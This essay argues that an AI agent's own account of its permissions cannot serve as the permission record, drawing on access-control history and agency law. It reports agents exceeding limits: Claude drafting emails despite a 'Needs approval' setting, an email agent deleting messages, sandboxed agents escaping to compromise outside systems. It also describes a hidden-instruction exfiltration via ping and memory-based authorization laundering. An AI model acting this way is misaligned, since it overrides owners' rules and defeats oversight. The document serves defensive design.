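# Why an AI agent's own account of its permissions cannot define them

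## What a permission reference is and how an agent's own account gets used as one

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands or sending payments. Companies that give agents access to mailboxes, payment systems and file stores have to decide which actions the agents may take. A *permission reference* is the record that people or software consult to decide this. The agent's own statement about what it may do is sometimes used as this record, often without anyone having decided that it should be, although people usually imagine a table of limits or a page of policy. A *self-report* is any statement by an agent about its abilities, conduct, role or authority.

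A hypothetical company sells lamps by post and uses an AI agent to answer customer mail. The company is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A customer writes that a $180 lamp arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent has tools to look up orders, send mail and issue refunds. The company describes the agent's *role*, the job it has been given, in the *system prompt*, which holds the standing instructions that a deploying organisation places in the model's input. These tell the agent to handle complaints, be fair and be quick. The finance manager keeps a separate *specification*, a written statement of what the agent may, must and must not do. The agent may refund up to $100 on its own under this specification, but a supervisor must approve anything larger.

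A model can have several principals at once. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names three: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude and typically address it through the system prompt, and the users who talk to it. Instructions in mail that an agent merely reads count as information, not as orders from a principal. If the lamp buyer's letter contains the line "the company has pre-approved refunds over $100", the agent learns that the letter makes this claim but learns nothing about its own refund limit.

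To pay the customer, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request for outside software to do something. Here the call names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The company's code, or Anthropic's servers, run the operation and return the result. Software outside the model therefore always carries out the call or refuses it, and that software is the *enforcement point*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that this point controls the action, not the data. An agent with full permission to read the order may still be unable to move the funds.

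### Can it, would it, may it

Whether the agent can issue the $180 refund, whether it would, and whether it may are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Whether it can depends on its *capability*, which is what it is able to do whether or not anyone allows it. A test of the refund tool would show this. If the payment service accepts any amount up to $5,000, for example, the agent can issue the refund. To find out whether it would do so when the customer is upset and it has been told to be quick, somebody could give it the same letter a hundred times and count how often it issues the refund. Whether it may depends on its *authority*, which is what a principal has allowed it to do. The finance manager's specification determines this, and it does not allow the agent to issue the refund without a supervisor.

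The first two answers are facts about the agent, and researchers have measured how well models report such facts. The third is a fact about what somebody else decided, so even a model with perfect insight into its own workings would have to look it up.

An agent with working credentials for an operation does not necessarily have permission to perform it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns against inferring authority from the mere availability of an operation, and the inference gets worse as the interface becomes more general. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that even valid permission to use an interface is not enough. A trading agent, for example, might keep its credentials through a market disruption that invalidates the assumptions on which its owner let it trade alone. In *SoK*, a survey of agent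 security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) also distinguish what an agent is permitted to do from what it *should* do. A $60 refund to an obvious fraudster is within the limit but still a mistake. A permission reference does not prevent mistakes of that kind, and this is not a defect in it.

### Recording, judging, enforcing

Somebody has to record what the agent may do, something has to check the $180 call against that record, and something has to enforce the decision. Access-control engineers have long kept these jobs separate. Shajari notes that XACML, an established standard for access policies, formalised separate roles for administration, decision and enforcement.

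Recording a permission requires *authorship*, which here means the power to make a rule binding, whoever drafts its words. The agent could draft the whole refund table, but the table would bind nobody until the finance manager adopted it. *Provable Compliance* (2026) describes a fuller record of this kind, a versioned register of who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long. It starts from the premise that "An agent has no authority of its own."

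In the guide to attribute-based access control from NIST, the US standards institute, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues define judging a request as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against policy. For the lamp, the subject is the office agent, the object is the order and the operation is a $180 refund. In the system that *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies, a decision service can allow a call, deny it or require a human's approval. The lamp refund requires approval, so the enforcement point holds the call until a supervisor acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in where to place the enforcement point. It has more information about the task if it is close to the model, but other routes may bypass it. Placing it close to the resource gives it firmer control but less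 context.

Judging requests well and enforcing the decisions does not correct a bad record of permissions. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested this by having one model keep notes on a company's changing permissions and giving a second model only those notes and a request. A hidden ledger computed what the company had actually authorized. In one case, an approver let a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrowed the grant to lunches. A purchasing record with no authority behind it later listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The note-taker added the phrase to its notes, and the second model ordered $6,000 of refreshments.

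When models updated structured notes step by step, the notes showed false authority for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests. Given notes with this error, the second model carried out the request in 99.0% of trials. When the notes were corrected and nothing else changed, it did so in 1 of 390 trials. The cases are synthetic, so the rates may not carry over to real offices, but the comparison is good evidence that the second model went ahead because of the false notes.

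### How the agent's word becomes the record

The most direct way to use an agent's account as a permission reference is to ask the agent. A developer adds what looks like a check before each refund: the model answers whether the company has authorized it, and a yes releases the payment. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software-security organisation OWASP, advises putting authorization in the downstream systems "rather than relying on an LLM to decide", and testing every request against policy. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app builders much the same advice. Excessive agency is still on OWASP's list of risks, ranking third in 2026, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

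An agent's own account can also enter less visibly, through the role field. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), the service that judges a call receives the tool, its arguments and the caller's role, which is a named set of permissions such as "analyst". If the model can fill in that field, it can write "supervisor", and the service will correctly apply the supervisor's rules to the $180 refund. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) prevent this by having the platform attach the agent's registered identity outside the arguments the agent controls, so the agent cannot choose which policy applies to its call.

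An agent's reading of its prompt can also become its permission reference. "Be fair, be quick" sets no refund ceiling, and "Handle my travel", the example in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, doesn't settle whether a non-refundable fare is acceptable. The model fills in what the prompt leaves out, and its reading becomes the operative limit. Explicit rules in the prompt help only partly. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), they cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. An agent can also lose an instruction it was given. Cerruti and colleagues cite an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. In February 2026, the agent lost that instruction when its software condensed the conversation, and it deleted over two hundred messages it was only supposed to review.

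Michael and Roesner (2026) report a similar case in a commercial product in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft anyway, and the logged request was tagged *approvalRequired: false*. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The inference had replaced the rule the user set. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026, but could not see how the decision was made because the product is closed. Of the 21 research systems they surveyed, five give users no way to state a policy and instead predict one from context.

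The last route is a reported approval. The office agent notes on the case that Dana in accounts approved the $180. That may be true, but the agent may have misread a message, or the customer's letter may have contained the sentence. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for agent memory, ties the authority of a sentence to the channel it arrived through, so outside text written to look like a principal's words gains no authority, however many copies an attacker plants. Under a related rule in Anthropic's constitution, a Claude instance that delegates work to other instances should treat what they return as information, not as a principal's instructions. Millstone and colleagues require approvals to travel on a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. The agent's note doesn't meet that standard, though Dana's click in the payment system would.

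A note-taking model can turn even an accurate log of past actions into a reported approval. Cerruti and colleagues fed the acting model's log lines back to the note-taking model, which created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 in a control run with neutral text. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, but legitimate work fell 14.3 points below the control by the third round.

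### The dilemma

Suppose the office agent correctly says that it may not refund $180. It may be right because it has read the finance manager's table and is repeating it. In that case the payment service can and should read the table itself, because the agent's restatement can at best match it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the same point about commerce between strangers. If an agent's permissions are in a public registry, the other party can verify its authority there and "need not trust the agent's representations".

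If no table exists, or the agent has not seen it, its answer is a guess produced by the same process that chose to propose the refund. Millstone and colleagues make a similar criticism of using prompts as a safeguard, because prompts ask "the same fallible reasoner" to interpret the task and to enforce its own limits. Whatever misled the agent about the refund, such as a vague prompt or a planted sentence in a letter, is still present when the agent is asked about its permissions.

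Many rules need interpretation, and a model can help apply them without defining them. For example, it can help judge whether a cracked lampshade counts as "damage in transit." People can check its answer as long as the rule exists somewhere the model does not control.

### A worked example of shared error

Asking an agent whether an action is permitted cannot catch the out-of-bounds actions it believes are allowed, even though a capable model may guess well overall. For example, with invented numbers, the lamp company's agent might propose 1,000 actions in a month, of which 50 are out of bounds, and believe that 40 of those 50 are allowed. Asking it before each action would stop at most 10. An outside check that compares each call with the finance manager's table, and misses a random 10% of the out-of-bounds calls, would stop about 45. Using both would stop about 46, made up of the 10 that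 the agent flags and 36 of the other 40.

An agent that misjudges 40 out of 50 cases can still be a good judge overall. Suppose it considered 400 out-of-bounds actions that month, recognised 360 of them and dropped 350. The payment system then receives the 10 it recognised but proposed anyway, plus the 40 it misjudged. Its accuracy over all 400 is 90%, the same as the outside check's, but by the time anyone asks the agent about its proposals, it has already dropped most of the cases it gets right.

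The word "random" matters because, if the refund table omits gift cards, a check against the table may pass every improper gift-card refund. A second model is not independent merely because it is a different model. In one of their procurement tests, Cerruti and colleagues had models write eight candidate sets of notes each. At least one set was fully correct in 54.2% of cases, but the writers picked out a correct set in 23.8%, and a separate reviewing model, given the same history, did so in 25.0%.

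Outside checks also block some actions they should allow. Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda Data tested their own design on mock business systems. In the main comparison, the rate of exposed secrets and forbidden effects fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of requests agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. The share of work that was both useful and safe rose by 21.8 percentage points. A lamp company might well accept that trade-off for refunds but not for routine replies.

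### What asking can still reveal

Questioning an agent can still be useful. Michael and Roesner established the violation from the log and used Claude's reply only as a lead to its cause. The reply established no permission, but it suggested that an inference from the prompt might be overriding the user's setting. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, and an agent that does so reports a gap in its instructions before acting.

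It also matters whether the agent says yes or no. Under the constitution, Claude can be less wary of unverified requests for more caution than of unverified requests to unlock something. The lamp company can treat self-reports the same way. It can let an agent's "no" or "not sure" hold a payment, which causes some delay, but never let its "yes" release one. It can also ask the agent which line of the refund table covers the case, which is more useful than asking whether the agent may pay. If the agent cites the limit for lamps when the customer wants a refund on a gift card, the finance manager needs to add a rule for gift cards.

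## Access control in early computing: programs do not certify their own rights

By the late 1960s, manufacturers were selling computers that many people could use at once. A faulty or hostile program could now damage another user's files, so designers kept the record of what each program was allowed to do where the program could not change it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe a register that holds two numbers: the lowest memory address the running program may use and the number of locations beyond it. Hardware checks every memory reference against these numbers. Saltzer and Schroeder write that if any running program could load the register with any value, "there would be no protection." The processor therefore accepts new values only while a particular bit is on. An ordinary program can turn that bit on only with an instruction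 that simultaneously hands control to the supervisor, the program that manages all the others.

### Lampson's access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave such records a general form. The things that need protecting, such as files and running processes, are *objects*. A *domain* is a context in which a program runs with certain powers. The *access matrix* has a row for each domain and a column for each object, and each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. This is part of Lampson's example:

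| | File 1 | File 2 | Process 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | owner\*, read\*, write\* | | |
| Domain 2 | read\* | write | wakeup |
| Domain 3 | read | owner\* | |

The program that handles files lets domain 3 read File 1 because the cell for that domain and file contains "read", but it blocks writes because the cell has no "write" entry. The asterisk is a copy flag, which lets a domain pass a right on, so domain 2 can give its "read" on File 1 to others but domain 3 cannot. Lampson included the flag because without it an owner could not stop an undebugged program from giving access away.

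An owner can add any right over its object to any row, including its own, so Domain 3 could grant itself "write" on File 2. Programs can sometimes enlarge their own rights, but only by using a right the matrix already records.

The lookup also depends on knowing which program made the request. In another of Lampson's idealised systems, when process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the sender's number, and the sender cannot affect it. Millstone and colleagues' design attaches an AI agent's identity to its calls in much the same way.

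### Anderson's reference monitor

An access matrix has no effect unless something checks it. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, so it commissioned a panel to plan the necessary research. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's conclusion that the main threat was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write any program. The defence had to limit each program to the references "authorized (by an external authority)" for its user.

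Anderson called the central idea a *reference monitor*. Every time a program refers to data, a device or another program, a mechanism checks the reference against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used a commercial system, GCOS III on the HIS 635 computer, to show how a design could fail. A register confined each user's program to its own memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program called the supervisor, most of which ran with that check switched off. The supervisor could not be trusted as the checking mechanism itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely and several teams had already broken into it.

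Suppose the system had instead relied on each program to report whether it was entitled to a file. This would violate the requirement that the check always run, because a program could open the file without running the code that reports its rights. Outside software could require a report at every access, but the program would still produce it, so the requirement that nobody tamper with the check would fail too. Anderson's malicious user, who wrote the program, could also write its report. With a language model, a sentence planted in a letter the model reads can change the report without anyone touching the code.

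A long run of correct answers would not show that a program can be trusted to report its own rights. The Air Force had used "tiger teams" to attack its systems, and Anderson noted that every known team had got in. Even if one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown, because another team might find another route. That was the reason for wanting a mechanism small enough to verify.

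### Complete mediation and least privilege

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They called *complete mediation* the primary underpinning of a protection system: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, as in Lampson's numbered messages. It also makes the saved results of earlier checks suspect. If the lamp company's payment service has a saved record that a supervisor approved refunds for one customer, somebody has to delete that record when the supervisor withdraws the approval.

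*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for people whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline withholds the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right manager. Restricting privileges this way limits the damage a mistake can cause. If the lamp company lowers the refund limit on its agent's credentials from $5,000 to $100 and routes larger refunds through a supervisor's account, it matters much less whether the agent is right about its limit.

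They also advised giving a program no access until somebody grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block legitimate work, which somebody then complains about, whereas nobody may notice a mistake in a rule that forbids access, which tends to let something through.

### Whether a program can ever gain a right

The matrix records what a program may do now, but a file's owner may also want to know what the program could obtain later. Saltzer and Schroeder show why this is hard to determine with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" The answer depends on whether O'Hara has access, can change the list of people who have access, can change who may change that list, and so on.

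Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, treated access control as a mathematical problem. In their model, each row of the access matrix represents a *subject*, such as a process, and subjects change the matrix by issuing commands. A command first tests whether specific cells contain the required rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. In their example, a process named Sam creates a file called Data and becomes its owner. Sam can then give another process, Joe, the "read" right because the command finds "own" in Sam's cell for that file.

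A starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that did not already contain it. An owner can always give its own rights away, so the analyst first removes the subjects that the owner trusts, then asks whether the others could spread the right without them.

No algorithm can answer this for every protection system. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule takes the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any of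 these machines:

1. Each tape cell used so far becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. A right is only a label, so "X" will serve as well as "read".
3. The machine's state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the head's position.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command.
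5. When the head moves past the last subject, a command creates a new one, so the tape never runs out.

For example, one rule might tell a machine that is in state *q* and reading X to write Y, move left and enter state *p*. The matching command checks that s1 owns s2 and that s2 holds *q* and X over itself. It then changes the entries as follows:

| Subject | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
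|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | W, *p* |
| s2 | X, *q* | Y |
| s3 | Y | Y |
| s4 | Z, end | Z, end |

At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix must follow the machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore also decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

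The imitation relies on creating subjects without limit and on commands that make several changes at once. Removing either one makes safety decidable. Without creation, the matrix has a fixed size. Ten subjects, 20 objects and four rights give 800 possible entries, each present or absent, so there are at most 2^800 different matrices, and a computer could in principle search them all. However, Harrison and colleagues proved that this version is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, so the time needed probably grows exponentially.

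If each command may perform only one operation, no command can create a subject and give it rights in the same step. New subjects therefore start with no rights and are interchangeable, which bounds the search for a leak. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the original proof wrongly ignored deletions. Deleting a right can empty a cell that a later command refills, which counts as a leak. Their corrected proof reaches the same conclusion. Harrison and colleagues acknowledged that systems this restricted are too simple to be realistic. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size.

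People can also prove individual cases. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, alice owns a file, and the only command that grants "read" requires somebody who already holds "read". Because nobody holds it to begin with, nobody can ever gain it.

An agent that can rewrite permission records might sincerely claim that it could never get access to the payroll. Neither the agent nor an outside auditor would have a general method for confirming this. The owner can make such a claim checkable by restricting the commands the agent may issue. A recent data-sharing design draws on this result by letting agents draft rules but not publish them.

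### The confused deputy

A system can check an accurate record of permissions at every access and still allow the wrong action. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a lightly altered case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, which translated users' code into a form the machine could run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Staff had modified the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file named (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL.

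Users could name a file to receive debugging output from the compiler. One user had learned the name of the billing file, (SYSX)BILL, and supplied it. When the compiler asked to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence to write there. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

The compiler did have the right to write to that file. A truthful report of its permissions would have confirmed this, as would a lookup in Lampson's matrix, and Tymshare would still have lost its records. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Tymshare had given it a licence to write statistics, and each user lent it their own authority by running it. The compiler was supposed to use the user's authority for the debugging file, but it had no way to indicate this to the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning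 Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) had described a related weakness, reporting that in most systems a service function could not determine who had called it and so could not judge whether the request was valid.

The obvious repairs did not work. The compiler could not reject all files in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to that directory. It could reject the name (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Limiting the compiler's licence to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it.

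Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose which authority to use. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority would now properly fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and others needed authority over things besides files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's answer was to use *capabilities*. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would hand over a ticket for the debugging file. A user with no right to write to the billing records would have no ticket that allowed it, and typing the file's name would achieve nothing. Hardy had feared that the tickets would fill the computer's storage, but systems built this way usually turned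 out smaller than equivalent ones that used access lists.

*On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* shows that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. A program that holds two valid capabilities may still use the wrong one.

The lamp company's agent is open to the same confusion. Suppose it may refund up to $100 on any order, and a customer's letter quotes a stranger's order number. The agent can truthfully say that it may refund $60 on that order. The payment service could prevent the mistaken refund by issuing a ticket only for orders in the logged-in customer's account. Delegation creates more deputies. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that if a task calls for one purchase and two agents are each allowed to make it, the company can end up with two purchases.

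### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, and several universities and security groups, applies this older work to AI agents. It treats the model as an operating system treats a user's program, without assuming that the model behaves well. An authorized user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and a reference monitor outside the model checks each action before it happens. Text the agent reads cannot add permissions. If the model proposes a forbidden action and the monitor blocks it, no security violation has occurred.

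One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will break out of whatever confines it. The researchers discuss an incident in which OpenAI was training and testing agents in separate sandboxes, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between sandboxes and send requests to the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

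The researchers blame incomplete mediation, excess privilege and poor control of information flow. The package service also resembles Hardy's compiler, since it used its own network access for callers who had none. Confinement may still work, but the incident shows that the monitor has to cover every shared service an agent can reach, which is difficult when those services are large.

The comparison with the 1970s is weaker for writing the policy than for enforcing it. Wei and Xiong argue that earlier access control assumed requests fixed by code that the principal trusted, whereas an agent chooses its requests as it goes. This overstates the change for enforcement, because Anderson's monitor was meant to withstand programs written by an enemy, but the difference does matter for deciding which permissions a job needs. Tymshare's compiler had a fixed job, and Tymshare's staff could list the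 files that job required. An agent told to prepare a report might draft it locally from approved records, or send the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions fitted exactly to the second plan would satisfy least privilege and still let the agent disclose data that the task did not require it to disclose.

Rules about actions can also fail to protect what the owner cares about. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not for *ping*, a network-testing command. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that *ping* performs. The owner needed a rule about where the keys could go, but the permission covered only the command's name.

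A second model could write the policy from the user's request, or judge each action as it comes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects this as the final safeguard because such a model offers no precise specification to verify, and an attacker can try to mislead it too. The paper instead calls for software that translates ordinary language into formal rules, with a check that the rules and the original wording give the same decision in every situation the system could reach. It acknowledges that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous, and leaves a workable approximation as an open problem. The lamp company's refund limit is easy to translate because it only compares two amounts, but somebody must decide which data are sensitive before a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" can become a formal check.

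## Agency law: why an agent's word does not prove its authority

A buyer who deals with a sales manager usually cannot see the manager's instructions, so courts have had to decide when a company must honour a deal that its manager had no permission to make. They do this under the law of agency, which defines an agent as a person who acts for a principal, under the principal's control, with the agreement of both. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software gives no such agreement, so these rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because courts have repeatedly dealt with human agents who vouched for their own authority.

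### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. An agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. An agent has *apparent authority* when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent is authorised and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's words or conduct. English courts, which often call this *ostensible* authority, reason that a company may not deny a manager's authority if its own words or conduct led an outsider to rely on it.

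Suppose the lamp company tells a human clerk to refund no more than $100. The clerk has actual authority up to that amount. If the company's website says that the refunds desk can settle any complaint, a customer who doesn't know about the limit may reasonably believe that the clerk can promise a $180 refund. The company may then owe the customer $180, even though the clerk exceeded the limit.

Actual authority depends on what the agent believes, but sincerity isn't enough, because the belief must be reasonable and fit what the principal communicated. A clerk who has read the $100 limit and still feels entitled to refund $180 has no authority to do so. The result could differ if the company had said only "be fair, be quick" and never shown the clerk the limit. A court might then find that the clerk reasonably understood those words to cover the larger refund, but it would decide this by interpreting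 the company's words, whatever the clerk said about them.

Apparent authority also has to come from the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries, says that such authority "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Lord Sumption explained in the Privy Council's *Kelly v Fraser* (2012) that every agent who makes a contract thereby claims authority to make it. If that claim were enough, no company could limit what its employees did in its name, because they could extend their own authority by lying about it.

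### Armagas v Mundogas: a manager vouches for himself

The House of Lords' *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)* (1986) is the leading English decision on this problem. Mundogas, which traded and shipped liquid gas, had an option to buy a gas carrier for $5.2 million and hoped to resell it at a profit. Two Danish shipowners, Jensen and Dannesboe, were interested, but only if Mundogas would hire the ship back from them for three years. Harald Magelssen, the Mundogas vice-president in charge of chartering, had authority to agree to a simple sale but not to the three-year hire, and he knew he could not get approval for the hire.

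Magelssen conspired with a shipbroker named Johannesen, who offered him "a piece of the ship". Johannesen told the buyers that Magelssen had no general authority to make such a deal but had asked for and received specific approval. The buyers agreed to pay $5.75 million for the ship and set up a company, Armagas, to own it. In June 1980 Magelssen signed the three-year charter in Copenhagen, at no less than $350,000 a month.

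Mundogas's management knew nothing about this charter. The conspirators arranged for Mundogas to hire the ship for 12 months at $365,000 a month, and planned to cover the rest of the three years with further one-year charters. Freight rates then fell, and when Mundogas tried to return the ship in April 1982, Armagas refused to take it back and relied on the three-year charter.

The trial judge found that Magelssen had neither actual nor ostensible authority to agree to the charter. The judge held Mundogas to it anyway because, in his view, by making Magelssen a vice-president and chartering manager, the company had given him ostensible authority to report its approval. The Court of Appeal reversed this decision, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal.

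A manager who falsely says that he has authority to sign does not bind his company. On the trial judge's view, the same manager would bind it by falsely saying that he had gone back to head office and obtained authority. Lord Justice Robert Goff thought it very unlikely that the law drew such a distinction, since in both cases the outsider has only the manager's word.

By signing the charter, Magelssen in effect told the buyers, Armagas, that he was entitled to sign it. Lord Keith, giving the reasons of the House of Lords, wrote that "no representation by Mr. Magelssen can help Armagas". The buyers needed a representation from Mundogas's responsible management. Their lawyers pointed to Magelssen's job title and to two earlier charters he had signed after conveying the company's specific approval. They also said there had been too little time to check with Mundogas. Lord Keith answered that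 the buyers knew the job did not carry this power, that they had not known about the earlier charters, and that the difficulty of checking was irrelevant.

Armagas also claimed damages for Magelssen's deceit, arguing that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The claim failed for much the same reason. The House of Lords held that an employer is liable for this kind of fraud if its own words or conduct led the victim to believe the employee was doing authorised business, whereas the buyers had relied on the conspirators.

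### First Energy: a manager reports a decision

Seven years later, the Court of Appeal held a bank to a loan offer from a manager who had said he could not approve loans. First Energy was negotiating for credit with a regional manager of Hungarian International Bank, who could discuss terms but told the company that only head office could approve the deal. He later wrote a letter that amounted to an offer, and First Energy accepted it. The court treated the letter as an implied statement that head office had approved the deal, and held that the manager's position gave him ostensible authority to communicate such approval.

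Magrath (1993), in *An agent's apparent authority*, reports Lord Justice Steyn's concern for "the reasonable expectations of honest men". Steyn thought a ruling for the bank would defeat those expectations and ignore how banks and their business customers negotiate loans. If customers had to telephone head office to confirm every letter from a branch, they would gain little from dealing with the branch.

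The decision seems hard to reconcile with Armagas, because here too the only evidence that the manager's superiors had agreed came from the manager himself. Koh and Bull (2012), in *Agency and partnership law [2011]*, observe that the case appears to get around the rule that an agent cannot "self-authorise". They also describe a 2011 case in which Singapore's Court of Appeal declined to extend the decision. Chia, the finance manager of Asia Pacific Breweries (Singapore), had used forged board resolutions to obtain loans from several banks. The banks argued that the company's most senior finance officer must have authority to say that the board had approved a loan and that the documents were genuine.

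The court rejected this because the company had never presented Chia as someone who could make those statements. He dealt with banks regularly and had unlimited authority over one genuine account, but that did not authorize him to speak for the board. The court also suggested that First Energy might depart radically from established law.

### Kelly v Fraser: how an agent becomes a channel

The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, reconciled the two English decisions in a Jamaican pension dispute. Michael Fraser, the head of the Island Life insurance company, moved J$14,722,000 from his previous employer's pension scheme into Island Life's. Only the trustees of the new scheme could accept the transfer. Clive Masters, who ran the company's employee benefits division, wrote to Fraser that the money had arrived and that the scheme had invested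 it. Fraser then received regular statements. The trustees did not know about any of this and had not approved the transfer.

When the scheme closed with a surplus, the trustees ignored the transferred money in working out Fraser's share, so he received J$866,688 instead of J$6,809,571. The Privy Council decided in his favour. Masters could not accept a transfer and never said that he had. But the trustees had left the running of the scheme to his division, and that work included telling members what had happened to their contributions. Fraser had also lost something by relying on the letter, because if he had known the truth, he could have asked the trustees to approve the transfer while they still had every reason to do so.

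Lord Sumption said that an agent does not acquire authority merely by claiming it. But a principal can organise its affairs so that one person makes decisions and another announces them. He gave the example of a company secretary, who cannot make the board's decisions but ordinarily reports them to outsiders. An agent's statement that somebody has approved a deal therefore binds the principal only if the principal has put the agent in a position to report such approvals. Sidley's *Commercial Litigation Update* (2019) reports that an English judge later called this "conduit authority".

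Kelly v Fraser leaves some doubt about First Energy. Its facts were easier, because Masters's division routinely confirmed transfers and the scheme had in fact taken the money. The letter in First Energy offered a large loan, which is closer to making the deal itself. The principle is clear enough, but courts can disagree about whether a particular job title or habit of dealing gives someone apparent authority to communicate the principal's approval.

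A principal can even make somebody a channel by staying silent. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal finds PSP liable for deceitful representations made by agent* describes a payment company whose agent used a company email address and signed himself "Head of Global Markets". Directors copied on the emails neither objected nor clarified his authority, and the court treated their silence as the company's conduct. The lamp company would take a similar risk if its AI agent signed letters as "refund supervisor" and managers who saw them did nothing.

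### Customers and payment systems

If the lamp company told customers that its AI agent would let them know when a supervisor had approved a refund, it would be making the agent its channel for reporting approvals. If the agent then wrongly told a customer that Dana in accounts had approved $180, the company might have to pay, assuming courts applied the rules for human agents.

Apparent authority protects outsiders such as the customer because they cannot see how a company has divided up its powers, whereas the company's payment service can look up whether Dana approved the refund. Fountain Court Chambers' *Tacking fraud* (2026) reports a recent English ruling that outsiders need to make inquiries only if they have reason to believe that the agent lacks authority. But under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, the payment service should check every request, suspicious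 or not.

*Pentium (BVI) Ltd v The Bank of Bermuda Ltd* shows why a company should not let one of two required approvers vouch for the other. A customer had told its bank to act only on instructions with two signatures. The bank argued that one signatory, who could not order a transfer alone, could still communicate the customer's approval. The judge explained that the second signature was required to prevent fraud by one person. If the bank could treat one signature as proof of the other, a signatory could forge a colleague's name and the bank would escape liability.

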